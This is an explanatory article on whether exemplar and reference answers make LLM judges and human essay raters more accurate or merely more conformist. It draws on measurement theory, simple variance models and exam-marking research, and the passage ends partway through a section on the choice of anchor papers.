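# Do exemplar answers make AI graders more accurate or only more conformist?

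## What is an AI grader shown, and why add an exemplar?

An AI grader is a large language model (LLM) that scores answers written by people or other models. Researchers mostly call it an "LLM judge". The model is given a prompt, a text that contains the instructions, the candidate answer to be graded, and usually the question. Many prompts also include an exemplar, a sample answer to compare with the candidate. Essay raters and translation judges used exemplars long before AI graders existed. An exemplar may help a grader see what is correct, or it may only set what the grader expects to see, a worry that also predates AI graders.

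Alexander Calandra's *Angels on a Pin* (1968) illustrates most of the problem. In Calandra's account, a colleague asked him to referee the grade on a physics exam question about how to find the height of a tall building with a barometer. The colleague expected students to measure the air pressure in the street and on the roof and calculate the height from the difference. One student proposed lowering the barometer from the roof to the street on a long rope and measuring the rope. The colleague wanted to give the answer zero, while the student wanted full marks.

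Calandra thought the student had a strong case, since he had answered the question "completely and correctly". But a high mark in a physics course certifies competence in physics, which the rope answer did not show. So Calandra gave the student six minutes to try again. This time he proposed dropping the barometer off the roof, timing its fall with a stopwatch and calculating the height from the formula for falling bodies. He received almost full credit, and then listed other methods, including comparing the shadows of the barometer and the building, and offering the barometer to the building's superintendent in exchange for the height. *Saturday Review* printed the essay as "A Modern Parable". In *The Old Barometer Story*, the physicist Richard Hake suspected that an editor had added that label. The story is useful here even if some of its details are inaccurate.

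The rope and stopwatch answers are both correct, but they pose different problems. The rope answer shows no physics, so the dispute is about what the exam should measure. The stopwatch answer does show physics, but it looks nothing like the answer the examiner had in mind, so a grader given only the pressure method could easily mark it down.

### Three versions of one prompt

A bare grading prompt for the barometer question could read as follows.

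> Score the student's answer to this physics exam question from 0 (no merit) to 5 (fully correct). Reply with the score alone.
>
> Question: How could you find a tall building's height using a barometer?
>
> Student's answer: Drop the barometer from the roof, time the fall with a stopwatch, and calculate the height from the time.

Here the model has to decide from its own knowledge whether the method works. A second version adds a reference answer, an ungraded exemplar that the prompt presents as correct or good.

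> Reference answer: Read the air pressure in the street and on the roof, and calculate the height from the difference.

The third version replaces the reference with scored exemplars, sample answers that come with the grades they earned. Essay examiners call them anchor papers.

> Scored example, 5 points: Read the air pressure in the street and on the roof, and calculate the height from the difference.
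>
> Scored example, 2 points: Air pressure falls as you climb, so the reading on the roof will be lower.
>
> Scored example, 0 points: Look up the height on the barometer's dial.

A reference answer gives the model one picture of success. Scored exemplars also indicate how much a given flaw should cost, which matters wherever partial credit exists. A rubric, a list of criteria and the points they earn, does a similar job in general terms, and graders often get one alongside an exemplar. (In mathematics and in British exams the usual name is a marking scheme.)

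Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, note that a general-purpose AI grader typically gets the prompt and the response, and sometimes a rubric or reference answer, while graders that check summaries also get the source document. That document differs from a reference summary because it is evidence about what is true, while the summary is only one person's way of condensing it.

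Adding a reference often changes the instructions too. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) gives two versions of a prompt for grading factual answers from 1 to 5. Without the correct answer, the grader rates how truthful and non-misleading the candidate answer is, and 5 means fully truthful. With the correct answer, the grader rates how consistent the candidate is with the reference, and 5 means fully consistent. The two scales are nearly equivalent for a question with one short answer. They differ for the barometer question, because the stopwatch method is true, but whether it is "consistent" with the pressure method depends on how one reads the word.

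### What the grader decides, and on what kind of task

The sample prompts above ask for a score on one answer, which researchers call pointwise grading. The main alternative is pairwise grading, in which the model picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the drawbacks of each. In pairwise grading, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so 10 systems make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950. Pointwise grading avoids this growth, but it can miss small differences between two answers, and its scores may drift when the developer swaps in a new grading model. Either format can include an exemplar. In pairwise grading, a reference answer appears beside both candidates, and the equivalent of a scored exemplar is a sample comparison with its verdict.

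A single-answer task, such as a sum or a factual question, has one correct result, while an open-ended task, such as a summary or an essay, can have many equally good answers. Kumar and colleagues found that a reference helped on single-answer questions but did harm on news summaries. The examiner mistook the barometer question for a single-answer task, although there are many ways to find the building's one height.

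Even a task with a single correct answer needs a rule for what counts as the same answer. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had people and models grade trivia answers against short references. They instructed the human graders to fail "December" when the reference was "December 20", but to pass "December 20, in Paris" if the extra detail was not wrong.

### Where exemplars are in use

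Benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare AI models, are the most familiar case. A program can grade a response by looking for the exact words of a stored answer, but that is too strict for free text. *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) gives the example of an exact-match program that rejects "atomic bomb" because the stored answer is "nuclear weapon". An AI grader given the same stored answer can mark the two as equivalent.

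*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of questions that people find easy, works this way. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro receives the question, the response, and either a correct answer or a rubric, and returns Yes or No under written rules on points such as number formats and units of time. A second model, Claude Fable 5.2, audited the responses marked wrong and flagged only 3% of them as possibly correct or defensible. This suggests that few of the grader's rejections were mistaken on questions of this type, but the audit could not find wrong answers that the grader had accepted.

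During training, a program may compare an AI model's attempts with a reference answer and turn the result into a reward, which steers the model toward attempts that score well. *VerifyBench* (2025) tests such reference-based reward systems. A grading error in training has wider effects than one on a benchmark, because the model learns from it. Some research projects use an AI grader only when a simpler check fails. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) first checks search answers for an exact match with a list of stored answers, then sends only the misses to an AI grader to catch correct answers that are worded differently.

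Exam marking is the third use. According to *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026), human markers calibrate themselves on sample responses, compare borderline cases, and revise the rubric when students give unexpected answers. A simple AI grader often marks each answer in isolation. Scored exemplars can supply some of the missing calibration, but not the rubric revision that Calandra's colleague needed. In that study's design, the instructor remains responsible for the final grade.

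### Reliability, validity and two biases

Reliability is how consistently an answer gets the same score from repeated gradings or different graders. Validity is how well scores track the quality they are meant to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) links each to a type of error. Random error lowers reliability by making scores vary from one grading to the next. Systematic error lowers validity by pushing scores in the same direction every time, so repeating the grading will not expose it.

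An AI grader can be consistent across repeat gradings and still be biased by the order in which answers appear. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 graders on pairs of answers, with each pair shown in both orders. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for agreement with themselves on repeat gradings. Yet Qwen 3 8B picked the answer in one of the two positions about 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased grader.

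Exemplars may cause two more specific errors. Similarity bias is an undeserved high score for an answer that resembles the exemplar. For example, a grader might give too much credit to a student who mentions air pressure in the street and on the roof but then botches the calculation. Dissimilarity bias is an undeserved low score for a good answer that differs from the exemplar, such as the stopwatch answer. A score counts as biased only if it is undeserved. On a single-answer task, most correct answers resemble the reference, and a grader is right to reward that resemblance.

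### How studies measure a grader

Five measures carry most of the evidence.

| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Share of answers on which two graders give the same verdict | Same verdict on 84 of 100 answers: 84% |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance; 0 is chance level, 1 is perfect | Agreement 0.84, chance 0.68: (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.50 |
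| False positive | A wrong answer that the grader accepts | 3 of 20 wrong answers accepted: a rate of 15% |
| Balanced accuracy | Mean of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected; 0.5 is chance | 90% of right answers accepted, 60% of wrong ones rejected: 0.75 |
| Mean absolute error | Average distance from a trusted score, in either direction | Off by 2, 0 and 4 marks on three essays: 2 marks |

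In the kappa example, two graders each pass 80 answers in 100. If they did so at random, they would both pass an answer 64% of the time and both fail it 4% of the time, so they would agree by chance on 68% of answers. Correcting for chance makes a large difference in practice. Norman and colleagues found that about 85% agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench, a widely used set of chat questions, corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48.

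Kappa can also mislead in the other direction. When nearly all the answers in a set are correct, chance agreement is so high that kappa can be low even for graders who rarely differ. Badshah and Sajjad found this in their own trivia data. Thakur and colleagues prefer Scott's pi, a similar statistic that computes chance agreement from the two graders' pooled verdicts. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) object to all such statistics because they measure consistency with another source of labels. Where the truth is known, they argue, one should measure accuracy against it.

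Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can be higher for a grader that misses more violations. Collot and colleagues compare two graders on 1,000 responses, of which 83 broke a rule. One grader caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses, while the other caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second grader has higher plain accuracy, 90% to 85%, because most of the responses were harmless. The first has higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75, because that measure gives both groups equal weight.

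The meaning of "false positive" depends on what the grader is looking for. In studies where the grader judges answers right or wrong, a false positive is a wrong answer accepted, and a false negative is a right answer rejected. But when the grader looks for errors in a text, as in much of the work by Kumar and colleagues, a false positive is a passage flagged as an error when it has none. Dissimilarity bias would show up as false negatives in the first kind of study and as false positives in the second.

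Mean absolute error suits exam marks, which have many levels. It doesn't show whether a grader scores too high or too low, so researchers often report the average signed error as well. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) shows why, using one model (glm4-32b) with differently worded instructions. When told to be exacting, the model had a mean absolute error of 5.57 and scored 2.97 too high on average. When told to be lenient, it had a mean absolute error of 15.35 and scored 15.23 too high on average, so nearly all of its error came from scoring too high.

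### Knowledge, or a pattern to match

There are two accounts of what an exemplar does. The first is that it supplies knowledge and a common standard. A grader that doesn't know the answer to a question cannot mark responses to it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, recommends reference answers for factual tasks where the model's knowledge may be unreliable. Zheng and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair of candidate answers in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt, but in only 3 of 20 with a reference answer.

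The sample is tiny and the model is old. Telling the model to reason step by step had already cut the failures to 6 without a reference. In one elementary problem, GPT-4 could find the solution when asked separately but went wrong after reading the candidates' answers. Part of the reference's benefit may therefore have been protection against a persuasive wrong answer, rather than knowledge the model lacked.

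On the second account, an exemplar supplies a pattern, and the grader rewards whatever fits it. The reworded prompt in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* comes close to telling the grader to do this. Graders who share a pattern will give more consistent verdicts even if the pattern is a bad one. Zheng and colleagues found that with three sample comparisons, 77.5% of GPT-4's verdicts stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped, up from 65.0%, but they warned that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

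Neither account is complete. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers replaced correct references with wrong ones and adjusted the candidate answers accordingly. The graders often disregarded the new references and relied on what they had learned in training, and their scores became unreliable. A grader that only matched answers to the reference would have followed the new one without trouble.

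Both accounts predict that graders with an exemplar will agree more, so a rise in agreement can't show which account is right. Their predictions differ for good answers that don't resemble the exemplar and poor answers that do. If the exemplar uses the pressure method, a grader that has learned the standard should still give the stopwatch answer close to 5 points, while one that matches answers to the exemplar should give it very few.

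## How can graders agree more and be less accurate?

Two graders can agree because both judge an answer correctly or because both make the same mistake. An exemplar can increase both kinds of agreement, and a small model shows when the harm outweighs the benefit.

### Quality, resemblance and noise

Suppose that a grader's score is the sum of three parts:

> score = quality + resemblance + noise

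Quality is how good the answer really is. Resemblance is the credit an answer gains for looking like the exemplar or loses for looking unlike it, and it is the same for all graders who use that exemplar. Noise is anything specific to one grader, such as a misread line or a personal dislike. We assume for now that these parts are unrelated, so good answers are no more likely than bad ones to resemble the exemplar.

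The variance of each part measures how widely it spreads the scores. (It is the average squared distance from the mean.) Variances of unrelated parts add up, which gives two formulas, where each word stands for the variance of that part:

> agreement = (quality + resemblance) ÷ (quality + resemblance + noise)
>
> accuracy = √(quality ÷ (quality + resemblance + noise))

Agreement here is the correlation between two graders' scores, and accuracy is the correlation between one grader's scores and true quality. A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. An answer's resemblance to the exemplar counts toward agreement because it influences both graders' scores, but it only adds error to the accuracy calculation.

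Suppose quality and noise each have a variance of 1. Without an exemplar, two graders' scores correlate with each other at 1 ÷ 2 = 0.50 and with quality at √(1 ÷ 2) = 0.71. If an exemplar's only effect is to add the same resemblance term, with variance 1, to both graders' scores, agreement rises to 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 and accuracy falls to √(1 ÷ 3) = 0.58.

That exemplar has no benefits, but most exemplars have some. A useful one also gives graders a common standard, which reduces their noise. If it halves the noise to 0.5 and adds a resemblance term of only 0.2, agreement rises to 0.71 and accuracy to 0.77.

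| Case | Resemblance | Noise | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exemplar | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Harmful exemplar | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Benign exemplar | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Break-even exemplar | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

An exemplar improves accuracy if it removes more error from noise than it adds by leading graders to reward resemblance to the exemplar. Agreement rises in all three exemplar cases and is highest in the break-even case, where accuracy does not change. Anyone who chose an exemplar by agreement alone would therefore prefer the break-even exemplar to the benign one.

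The variances are invented, so they show what can happen but are not evidence of how often it does. The model also leaves out general leniency. If a grader adds three marks to every answer, the marks are wrong but the correlations don't change.

### More graders, same error

Averaging several graders' scores is the usual way to reduce noise, but it doesn't reduce an error that all the graders share. Averaging ten graders without an exemplar cuts the noise variance to 0.1 and raises accuracy from 0.71 to 0.95. Ten graders with the harmful exemplar reach only 0.69, and even an unlimited number of them would only match a single grader without an exemplar.

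Their averages would still look very reliable. In the model, the average scores from two separate panels of 15 graders given the harmful exemplar correlate at 0.97 with each other but at only 0.70 with quality. Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017) acknowledge this possibility in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, where they discuss a rating method that averages at least 15 judgements per translation. Repeat runs had produced almost identical scores, but they note that the two sets "could in fact both be biased in the same way".

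AI graders share errors even when they have no exemplar. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent graders. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open-weight models were equivalent to 3.51 independent graders, even when their verdicts were unanimous. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three LLM graders repeated another grading model's errors on a health benchmark 55.8% of the time, compared with a baseline of 27.5%.

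For AI graders, the model therefore needs to include a fourth part, the error they share before they see an exemplar. Raw agreement reflects this error as well as quality and resemblance.

### When good answers do resemble the exemplar

So far we have treated resemblance to the exemplar as pure error, but on a single-answer task, credit for resemblance is partly credit for quality. If the harmful exemplar's resemblance and noise variances are both still 1, but resemblance correlates with quality at 0.5, agreement and accuracy are both 0.75. The exemplar now improves accuracy without reducing noise. With these variances, it does so whenever the correlation is above about 0.37.

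Resemblance to the exemplar can also be negatively correlated with quality, for instance on a creative task where the best answers are the least conventional. At a correlation of −0.5, accuracy drops to 0.35, half of what it was without an exemplar. Agreement stays at exactly 0.50 because the shared credit for resemblance cancels part of the shared credit for quality, so measuring agreement would not reveal the loss of accuracy.

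Even an exemplar that helps on average can hurt particular answers. With the benign exemplar, an answer whose resemblance to it is two standard deviations below average loses about 0.9 points, on a scale where one standard deviation of quality is 1 point. If the exemplar describes the pressure method, the stopwatch answer to the barometer question could lose this much and get an undeservedly low mark, even though the exam's marks would be more accurate overall.

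### When the human scores share the bias

Researchers usually validate an AI grader by comparing its scores with human ones. This works if the AI's errors are unrelated to the human raters' errors. But if the human raters used the same exemplar as the AI grader, their scores also depend partly on how closely an answer resembles it, and an AI grader that reproduces this bias will appear more accurate.

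The table shows what happens when a developer adds the harmful exemplar to an AI grader's prompt. Each figure is the correlation between the AI grader's scores and the scores the developer treats as the truth. The human raters have the same noise variance as the AI grader.

| Scores treated as the truth | AI grader without exemplar | AI grader with exemplar |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0.71 | 0.58 |
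| One human, no exemplar | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| One human, same exemplar | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Average of many humans, same exemplar | 0.50 | 0.82 |

The exemplar has made the AI grader worse, but the last two rows show a large improvement. Adding more human raters makes this false improvement look larger, because averaging removes their noise and leaves their shared bias. Comparing the grader with a single noisy human who never saw the exemplar gives lower correlations, but they correctly show that the grader got worse.

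This contamination can arise even when an exam board follows normal practice. A board might train its markers on one specimen answer, give an AI grader the same specimen, and then check the AI's marks against the markers'. To detect the problem, it would need a second set of marks from people who had not seen the specimen.

Even those marks may be biased. Calandra's colleague expected the pressure method without a written reference answer. Human raters who share a textbook or a teacher can also share a bias toward answers that resemble the one they learned, and hiding the exemplar will not remove it.

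### Tests that separate accuracy from conformity

One test is to give some graders the same exemplar and others different exemplars of equal quality. All the graders respond to the quality of the answer, but only those with the same exemplar also share a response to how closely the answer resembles it. The gap in agreement between the two groups is therefore resemblance's share of the total variance. For the harmful exemplar, agreement is 0.67 with the same exemplar and 0.33 with different ones, so resemblance accounts for a third of the variance. For the benign exemplar, the figures are 0.71 and 0.59, so resemblance accounts for 12%.

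Adding a group of graders with no exemplar provides a baseline, which in the model is an agreement of 0.50. Agreement rises above that level when graders get different benign exemplars, which means the exemplars removed more noise than they added resemblance, and falls below it when graders get different harmful ones. Agreement between graders with different exemplars therefore rises and falls with accuracy, and researchers can measure it without true scores.

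There are several complications in practice:

- **Similar exemplars.** If all the "different" exemplars use air pressure, the graders still share a preference for air pressure, and the gap will understate the effect.
- **Small samples.** With 100 answers and one pair of graders per condition, the margin of error on a gap of 0.12 is roughly 0.16. Ma and colleagues dispute a reported gap among translation judges partly on statistical grounds.
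- **Errors that AI graders already share.** These raise agreement in every group, so they do not create a gap. But an exemplar that corrects a common misconception may reduce agreement while improving accuracy.

Swapping the reference requires only one grader, who scores the same answer twice, using a different valid exemplar each time. The answer is the same, so any difference between the two scores comes from noise or from how closely the answer resembles each exemplar. Repeat gradings with the same exemplar show how much of the difference is noise. With the harmful exemplar, the difference between two scores has a variance of 2 when the exemplar stays the same and 4 when it is swapped.

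Ma and colleagues, who defined similarity and dissimilarity bias for translation, had professional translators correct each machine translation and used the corrected version as its reference. This reference differs from the candidate only where the candidate is wrong, so a good translation cannot lose marks for unusual wording. A translation that scores low against the ordinary reference but high against its own corrected version is a likely case of dissimilarity bias. The opposite pattern suggests similarity bias.

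*Judging Against the Reference* swaps in a wrong reference, which tests whether the grader relies on the exemplar over its own knowledge. The result is harder to interpret, because a grader that follows a wrong reference may be matching patterns or sensibly relying on it when the grader lacks knowledge of the subject.

Researchers can also collect valid but unusual answers and measure how an exemplar changes their scores. Ordinary test sets contain few such answers, so overall accuracy can rise even when the grader gets worse at scoring them. Suppose that 10 answers in a set of 100 are valid but unusual. Without an exemplar, a grader scores 72 of the 90 ordinary answers and 8 of the 10 unusual ones correctly, for an overall accuracy of 80%. With an exemplar, it scores 84 of the ordinary answers correctly but only 2 of the unusual ones. Its overall accuracy rises to 86%, although it now wrongly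 marks down most of the students who gave unusual answers.

The unusual answers need independent proof that they are valid, such as a verdict from an expert who has not seen the exemplar. It also helps to include poor answers that resemble the exemplar, such as a pressure answer with a botched calculation. An exemplar that only makes a grader stricter will lower both groups' scores. But if the grader is matching answers to the exemplar, the stopwatch answer will lose marks and the botched pressure answer will gain them.

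### Can there be validity without reliability?

Educational researchers argued about agreement and accuracy decades before AI graders existed. The traditional view, as *Theory Under Construction* explains, was that a test cannot be valid if graders cannot score it consistently. A version of this holds in the variance model, where accuracy can never exceed the square root of agreement. If graders' scores correlate with each other at 0.50, they cannot correlate with quality above 0.71.

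In *Can There Be Validity Without Reliability?* (1994), the educational measurement theorist Pamela Moss argued, against the traditional view, that there can be, "if reliability is defined as consistency among independent measures" (quoted in Learning Spy's *when assessment fails*). She was concerned about what testers give up to achieve that consistency. In a portfolio, a collection of a student's work, the tasks may differ from student to student. Moss thought that agreement between independent readers could then fall too low for important decisions, as O'Neill recounts in *Reframing Reliability for Writing Assessment* (2024). Testers can restore agreement by standardizing the tasks, but standardized tasks cannot capture some kinds of intellectual work, so the scores become more consistent but measure less of what matters.

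Moss proposed an alternative from hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, in which readers who know the context would interpret a student's work as a whole and debate their differences. *Theory Under Construction* notes that educators already make hiring and tenure decisions this way, and that Moss wanted to add an option without overturning reliability as a principle. Matters, Pitman and O'Brien (1998), in *Validity and reliability in educational assessment and testing*, quote her remark that consensus "is no guarantor of objectivity".

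Markers can agree closely even when the work they grade varies. Matters and colleagues describe a study in Queensland, Australia, where schools set their own assessment tasks. Pairs of markers independently rated 546 folders of student work, and their reliability index was 0.94 whether or not they could consult the school's criteria. This weakens the case that such assessments must have low agreement, but the index doesn't measure whether the marks were right.

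Debate could help readers who grade with an exemplar, since one of them may point out that the stopwatch method is good physics. But a confident reader could also persuade the others that only the pressure method counts. Once the readers settle on a joint verdict, we no longer have independent scores to tell which happened.

Measurement theory's reply depends on what "reliability" means. Mislevy (1994), in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?*, agrees with Moss if the word refers only to particular statistics, such as the correlation between raters. He disagrees if it means the credibility of the evidence for a given conclusion. People who accept weak evidence uncritically may be right by luck, but he does not call their conclusion valid. In a later reply that O'Neill quotes, he adds that a measure with no reliability in this second sense "would consist only of error". Li (2003),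 in *The Resolution of Some Paradoxes Related to Reliability and Validity*, also attributes some of the controversy to inconsistent definitions of reliability.

Mislevy's distinction matters for exemplars because the same graders can have two reliability figures. With the harmful exemplar, their reliability is 0.67 if everyone uses the same exemplar and 0.33 if the exemplars vary. The higher figure is the right one for predicting whether a second grader with the same exemplar would repeat a score. The lower figure is more relevant to a claim about the quality of the answer, because a student's mark should not depend on which good answer the examiner happened to choose as the exemplar. Generalizability theory, a statistical approach that O'Neill reports one researcher recommending for essay tests, allows for several sources of error at once, and the choice of exemplar can be one of them.

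## What have anchor papers done for human essay raters?

Essay examiners use anchor papers because readers left to their own standards disagree widely. In Diederich, French and Carlton's *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), 53 readers graded the same 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-grade scale, with no criteria given. The readers were English teachers, social and natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven. 101 of the papers received all nine, according to *from the archives* (2011), a post on the education blog kitchen table math.

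The median correlation between two readers was 0.31. Averages ranged from 0.22 for business executives to 0.41 for English teachers, so the mix of professions explains some of the disagreement but far from all of it. Under the square-root limit described earlier, a typical reader's grades could correlate with true quality at no more than 0.56. An exam board would have to average the grades of nine such readers to reach a reliability of 0.80.

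More than half of the variation in grades was random or peculiar to one reader, the kind of error a common standard should reduce. But Diederich and colleagues also found five "schools of thought", groups of readers whose grades tended to rise and fall together. The schools differed in whether they cared most about ideas, form, style, mechanics or wording. If readers from one school choose the anchor papers, the other four schools may adopt its priorities when they grade. Agreement will then rise whether or not that school is the best judge of good writing.

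The alternative is to average several readers and let them disagree. In a 2005 review of research on marking, Meadows and Billington describe how Wiseman (1949) had teams of four mark each composition in an exam for 11-year-olds. He chose markers who were self-consistent but did not expect them to agree with one another, because he thought different viewpoints gave a truer overall picture. He reported reliabilities of up to 0.95, although critics doubted that he was measuring agreement between markers. Britton, Martin and Rosen (1966) then compared the two approaches on 500 school essays. The combined marks of four markers were significantly more reliable than those of single examiners, even though the single examiners had been briefed very carefully.

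Multiple marking has since disappeared from British public exams, partly because the boards cannot recruit enough examiners. One board, AQA, handled about 8.5 million scripts in summer 2004. With one marker per script, a board has to rely on training that marker to apply the common standard.

### From range-finding to live scoring

In large American testing programs, the process usually runs as follows.

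1. In range-finding, a panel of experienced raters reads a sample of real student papers, scores them independently and discusses the differences. The panel then picks papers that represent each score on the rubric. These are the anchor papers, and they usually come with notes on why each one earned its score.
2. New raters study the anchors alongside the rubric. They score a set of practice papers and compare their scores with the panel's.
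3. The raters take a qualifying test on a further set of papers. Those who match the panel's scores often enough may start live scoring.
4. During live scoring, supervisors re-mark samples of each rater's work or slip in papers that the panel has already scored.

British exam boards use a similar system with a steeper hierarchy. A principal examiner sets the question paper, drafts the mark scheme and finalizes it after students have sat the exam. Team leaders hear the details first and can suggest changes. The other examiners learn the scheme at a standardization meeting and receive exemplar scripts that the principal examiner has marked. Meadows and Billington say the system rests on the belief that marks are more "true" the higher the marker ranks.

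The checks during marking follow the same logic. *Estimation of inter-rater reliability* (2013) used "seed scripts" from OCR, another British board, and compared examiners' marks with definitive marks that the board had set in advance. According to *How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners*, many exams have a tolerance, which is how far an examiner's marks may differ from those of the principal examiner or team leader. An examiner whose marks fall outside it is not considered acceptable.

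Wolf (1995), as summarized by Meadows and Billington, favored real scripts over better written criteria because examples of students' work communicate a standard, while criteria separated from the work could fit many levels of achievement. "Explains the causes clearly" could describe a good answer from a 12-year-old or from a doctoral student. But Sadler (1987) had argued that exemplars of the same standard differ from one another, and that a few of them cannot define a standard that depends on several criteria. One anchor paper may have earned 4 points for strong ideas in clumsy prose, and another for weaker ideas in clear prose, so a rater who sees only one has to guess which of its features matter.

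At each stage, a rater succeeds by matching the panel. If the panel keeps only the papers its members agreed on, it discards those that divided them, probably including many unusual ones. The raters then learn the standard from typical work. In the barometer case, a rater could pass the qualifying test without seeing an answer like the stopwatch method.

The monitoring can also make agreement look better than it is, because senior examiners in Britain have usually re-marked scripts with the original marks and comments in view. Murphy (1979) asked experienced examiners to re-mark some scripts this way and others with the marks and comments removed. Removing them lowered the correlations between markers from around 0.95 to about 0.85. McVey (1975) found the same effect in engineering exams, where the second marker tended to "lock" onto the first marker's figures. Other researchers found no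 such effect. When Wilmut (1984) removed the marks from some scripts and both marks and comments from others, the examiners' decisions did not change.

Massey and Foulkes (1994) defended showing the first mark to a second marker, arguing that the second marker may learn something from it and that independence is not a virtue in itself. That may be right if the aim is to give one student a fair mark, but it makes the correlation between the two marks a poor measure of how well two people would agree on their own. The examiners in Murphy's study saw a mark on the script they were judging, which is a much stronger cue than a mark on somebody else's script, so we can't use Murphy's figures to estimate how much anchor papers increase agreement between raters.

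### What do exemplars add to a mark scheme?

Much of the research that seems to support anchor papers is about rubrics. Rezaei and Lovorn (2010), in *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, cite Jonsson and Svingby's 2007 review of rubric studies as evidence that teachers mark more reliably with a rubric. They add that an effective rubric should be specific to the topic, score each criterion separately, and come with exemplars. Even if such a package works, that does not show what the exemplars contributed. Haswell and Elliot, who have compiled a research bibliography on the early history of essay scoring, treat anchor essays as one part of a testing "ecology" that also includes the topics, the time allowed, the rating scale, the training and how scores are combined.

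Studies of rater training have the same problem, and their results are mixed. Meadows and Billington report that Breland and Jones (1988) compared raters who trained and worked together with raters who received written instructions by post and worked at home. Reliability was 0.75 for the first group and averaged 0.62 for the second. The first group had discussion, supervision and training on the specific topics, any of which may have helped. In Black (1962), 19 examiners marked the same script ten days after a briefing, and their marks ranged from 24% to 54%. Shaw (2002) sent examiners feedback after every batch of scripts, and reliability stayed at about 0.77.

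AlphaPlus' *Standardisation methods, mark schemes, and their impact on marking reliability* (2014), a review for England's exam regulator, analyzed 76 articles and concluded that the evidence about which features of training improve accuracy is "neither coherent nor strong".

In *Tools for the trade* (2002), Jackie Greatorex, Jo-Anne Baird and John Bell describe an experiment they ran, one of the few in which the exemplars themselves varied. The participants were examiners for an English GCSE, an exam that students in England take at 16. All had a mark scheme that divided the marks into bands and described the work typical of each. One group received no exemplar scripts. A "prototypical" group received scripts from the middle of each band, and a "threshold" group received scripts with the lowest marks in each band. The principal examiner had marked all the exemplars and explained the marks.

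The exemplars did not improve accuracy. The average distance between an examiner's marks and the principal examiner's did not differ significantly among the three groups. Meadows and Billington report that the group with no exemplars marked most accurately, but since the difference was not significant, this is only weak evidence that exemplars did harm.

The prototypical scripts did change the direction of the errors, as examiners who had them marked more strictly than either of the other groups. The researchers suggested that examiners are used to thinking about the borderlines between bands, and so mistook the mid-band scripts for borderline ones. Suppose a band runs from 11 to 15 marks and the exemplar earned 13. An examiner who believes the exemplar only just belongs in the band will put a 12-mark script in the band below. So even a correctly marked exemplar can mislead raters if they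 misunderstand which part of the scale it represents. The researchers recommended showing examiners the range of work within each band.

Two features of the experiment limit what the null result shows. The examiners were already familiar with GCSE marking and probably had a standard in their heads, so they had less to learn from the exemplars. The experiment also defined accuracy as closeness to the principal examiner's marks, so it could not detect a bias that the principal and the other examiners shared.

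A companion experiment tested whether meetings affected how reliably 45 assistant History examiners marked. All of them received the mark scheme and exemplar scripts, so the experiment shows only what discussion adds to exemplars. The examiners marked a small sample of scripts and then joined one of three groups. In one group, the principal examiner ruled on how to interpret the mark scheme, while another decided by consensus and the third did not meet. The groups did not differ significantly in reliability when they marked a second sample.

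In *What makes marking reliable*, AQA's abstract of their journal article on both experiments, Baird, Greatorex and Bell conclude that neither exemplar scripts nor discussion improved reliability. The examiners still considered both useful. Of the 45, 35 returned a questionnaire that asked how useful each procedure was for standardizing marking, on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave the mark scheme and the meeting 6.25 each, exemplar scripts 5.40, and discussion with other examiners 5.17. Those who had not met rated discussion at 5.67, while those who had met and heard the principal examiner's rulings rated it at 4.00. Examiners seem to have valued discussion most when they had missed it, which is a reason not to treat their approval as evidence that a procedure works.

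Beginners may have more to gain. *Must examiners meet in order to standardise their marking* doubts the value of meetings only for experienced examiners. Weigle (1999), cited by Meadows and Billington, found that inexperienced raters could be significantly harsher than experienced ones before training, and that the gap disappeared afterwards. Powers and Kubota (1998) trained people who had never scored essays for a testing company. The trainees became significantly better at giving the "correct" scores, although several had been as accurate as the experienced raters before training. Both studies tested training as a whole, so neither shows whether a beginner needs the anchor papers or would learn as much from the rubric and some feedback.

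### Different anchors, different scores

If anchor papers only clarified the rubric, the choice between good sets should matter little. *The critical role of anchor paper selection in writing assessment* (2009) tested whether the choice matters. Two groups of raters scored the same pieces of writing with the same rubric, but one group had anchors from the students' own grade level and the other had anchors from across three grade levels.

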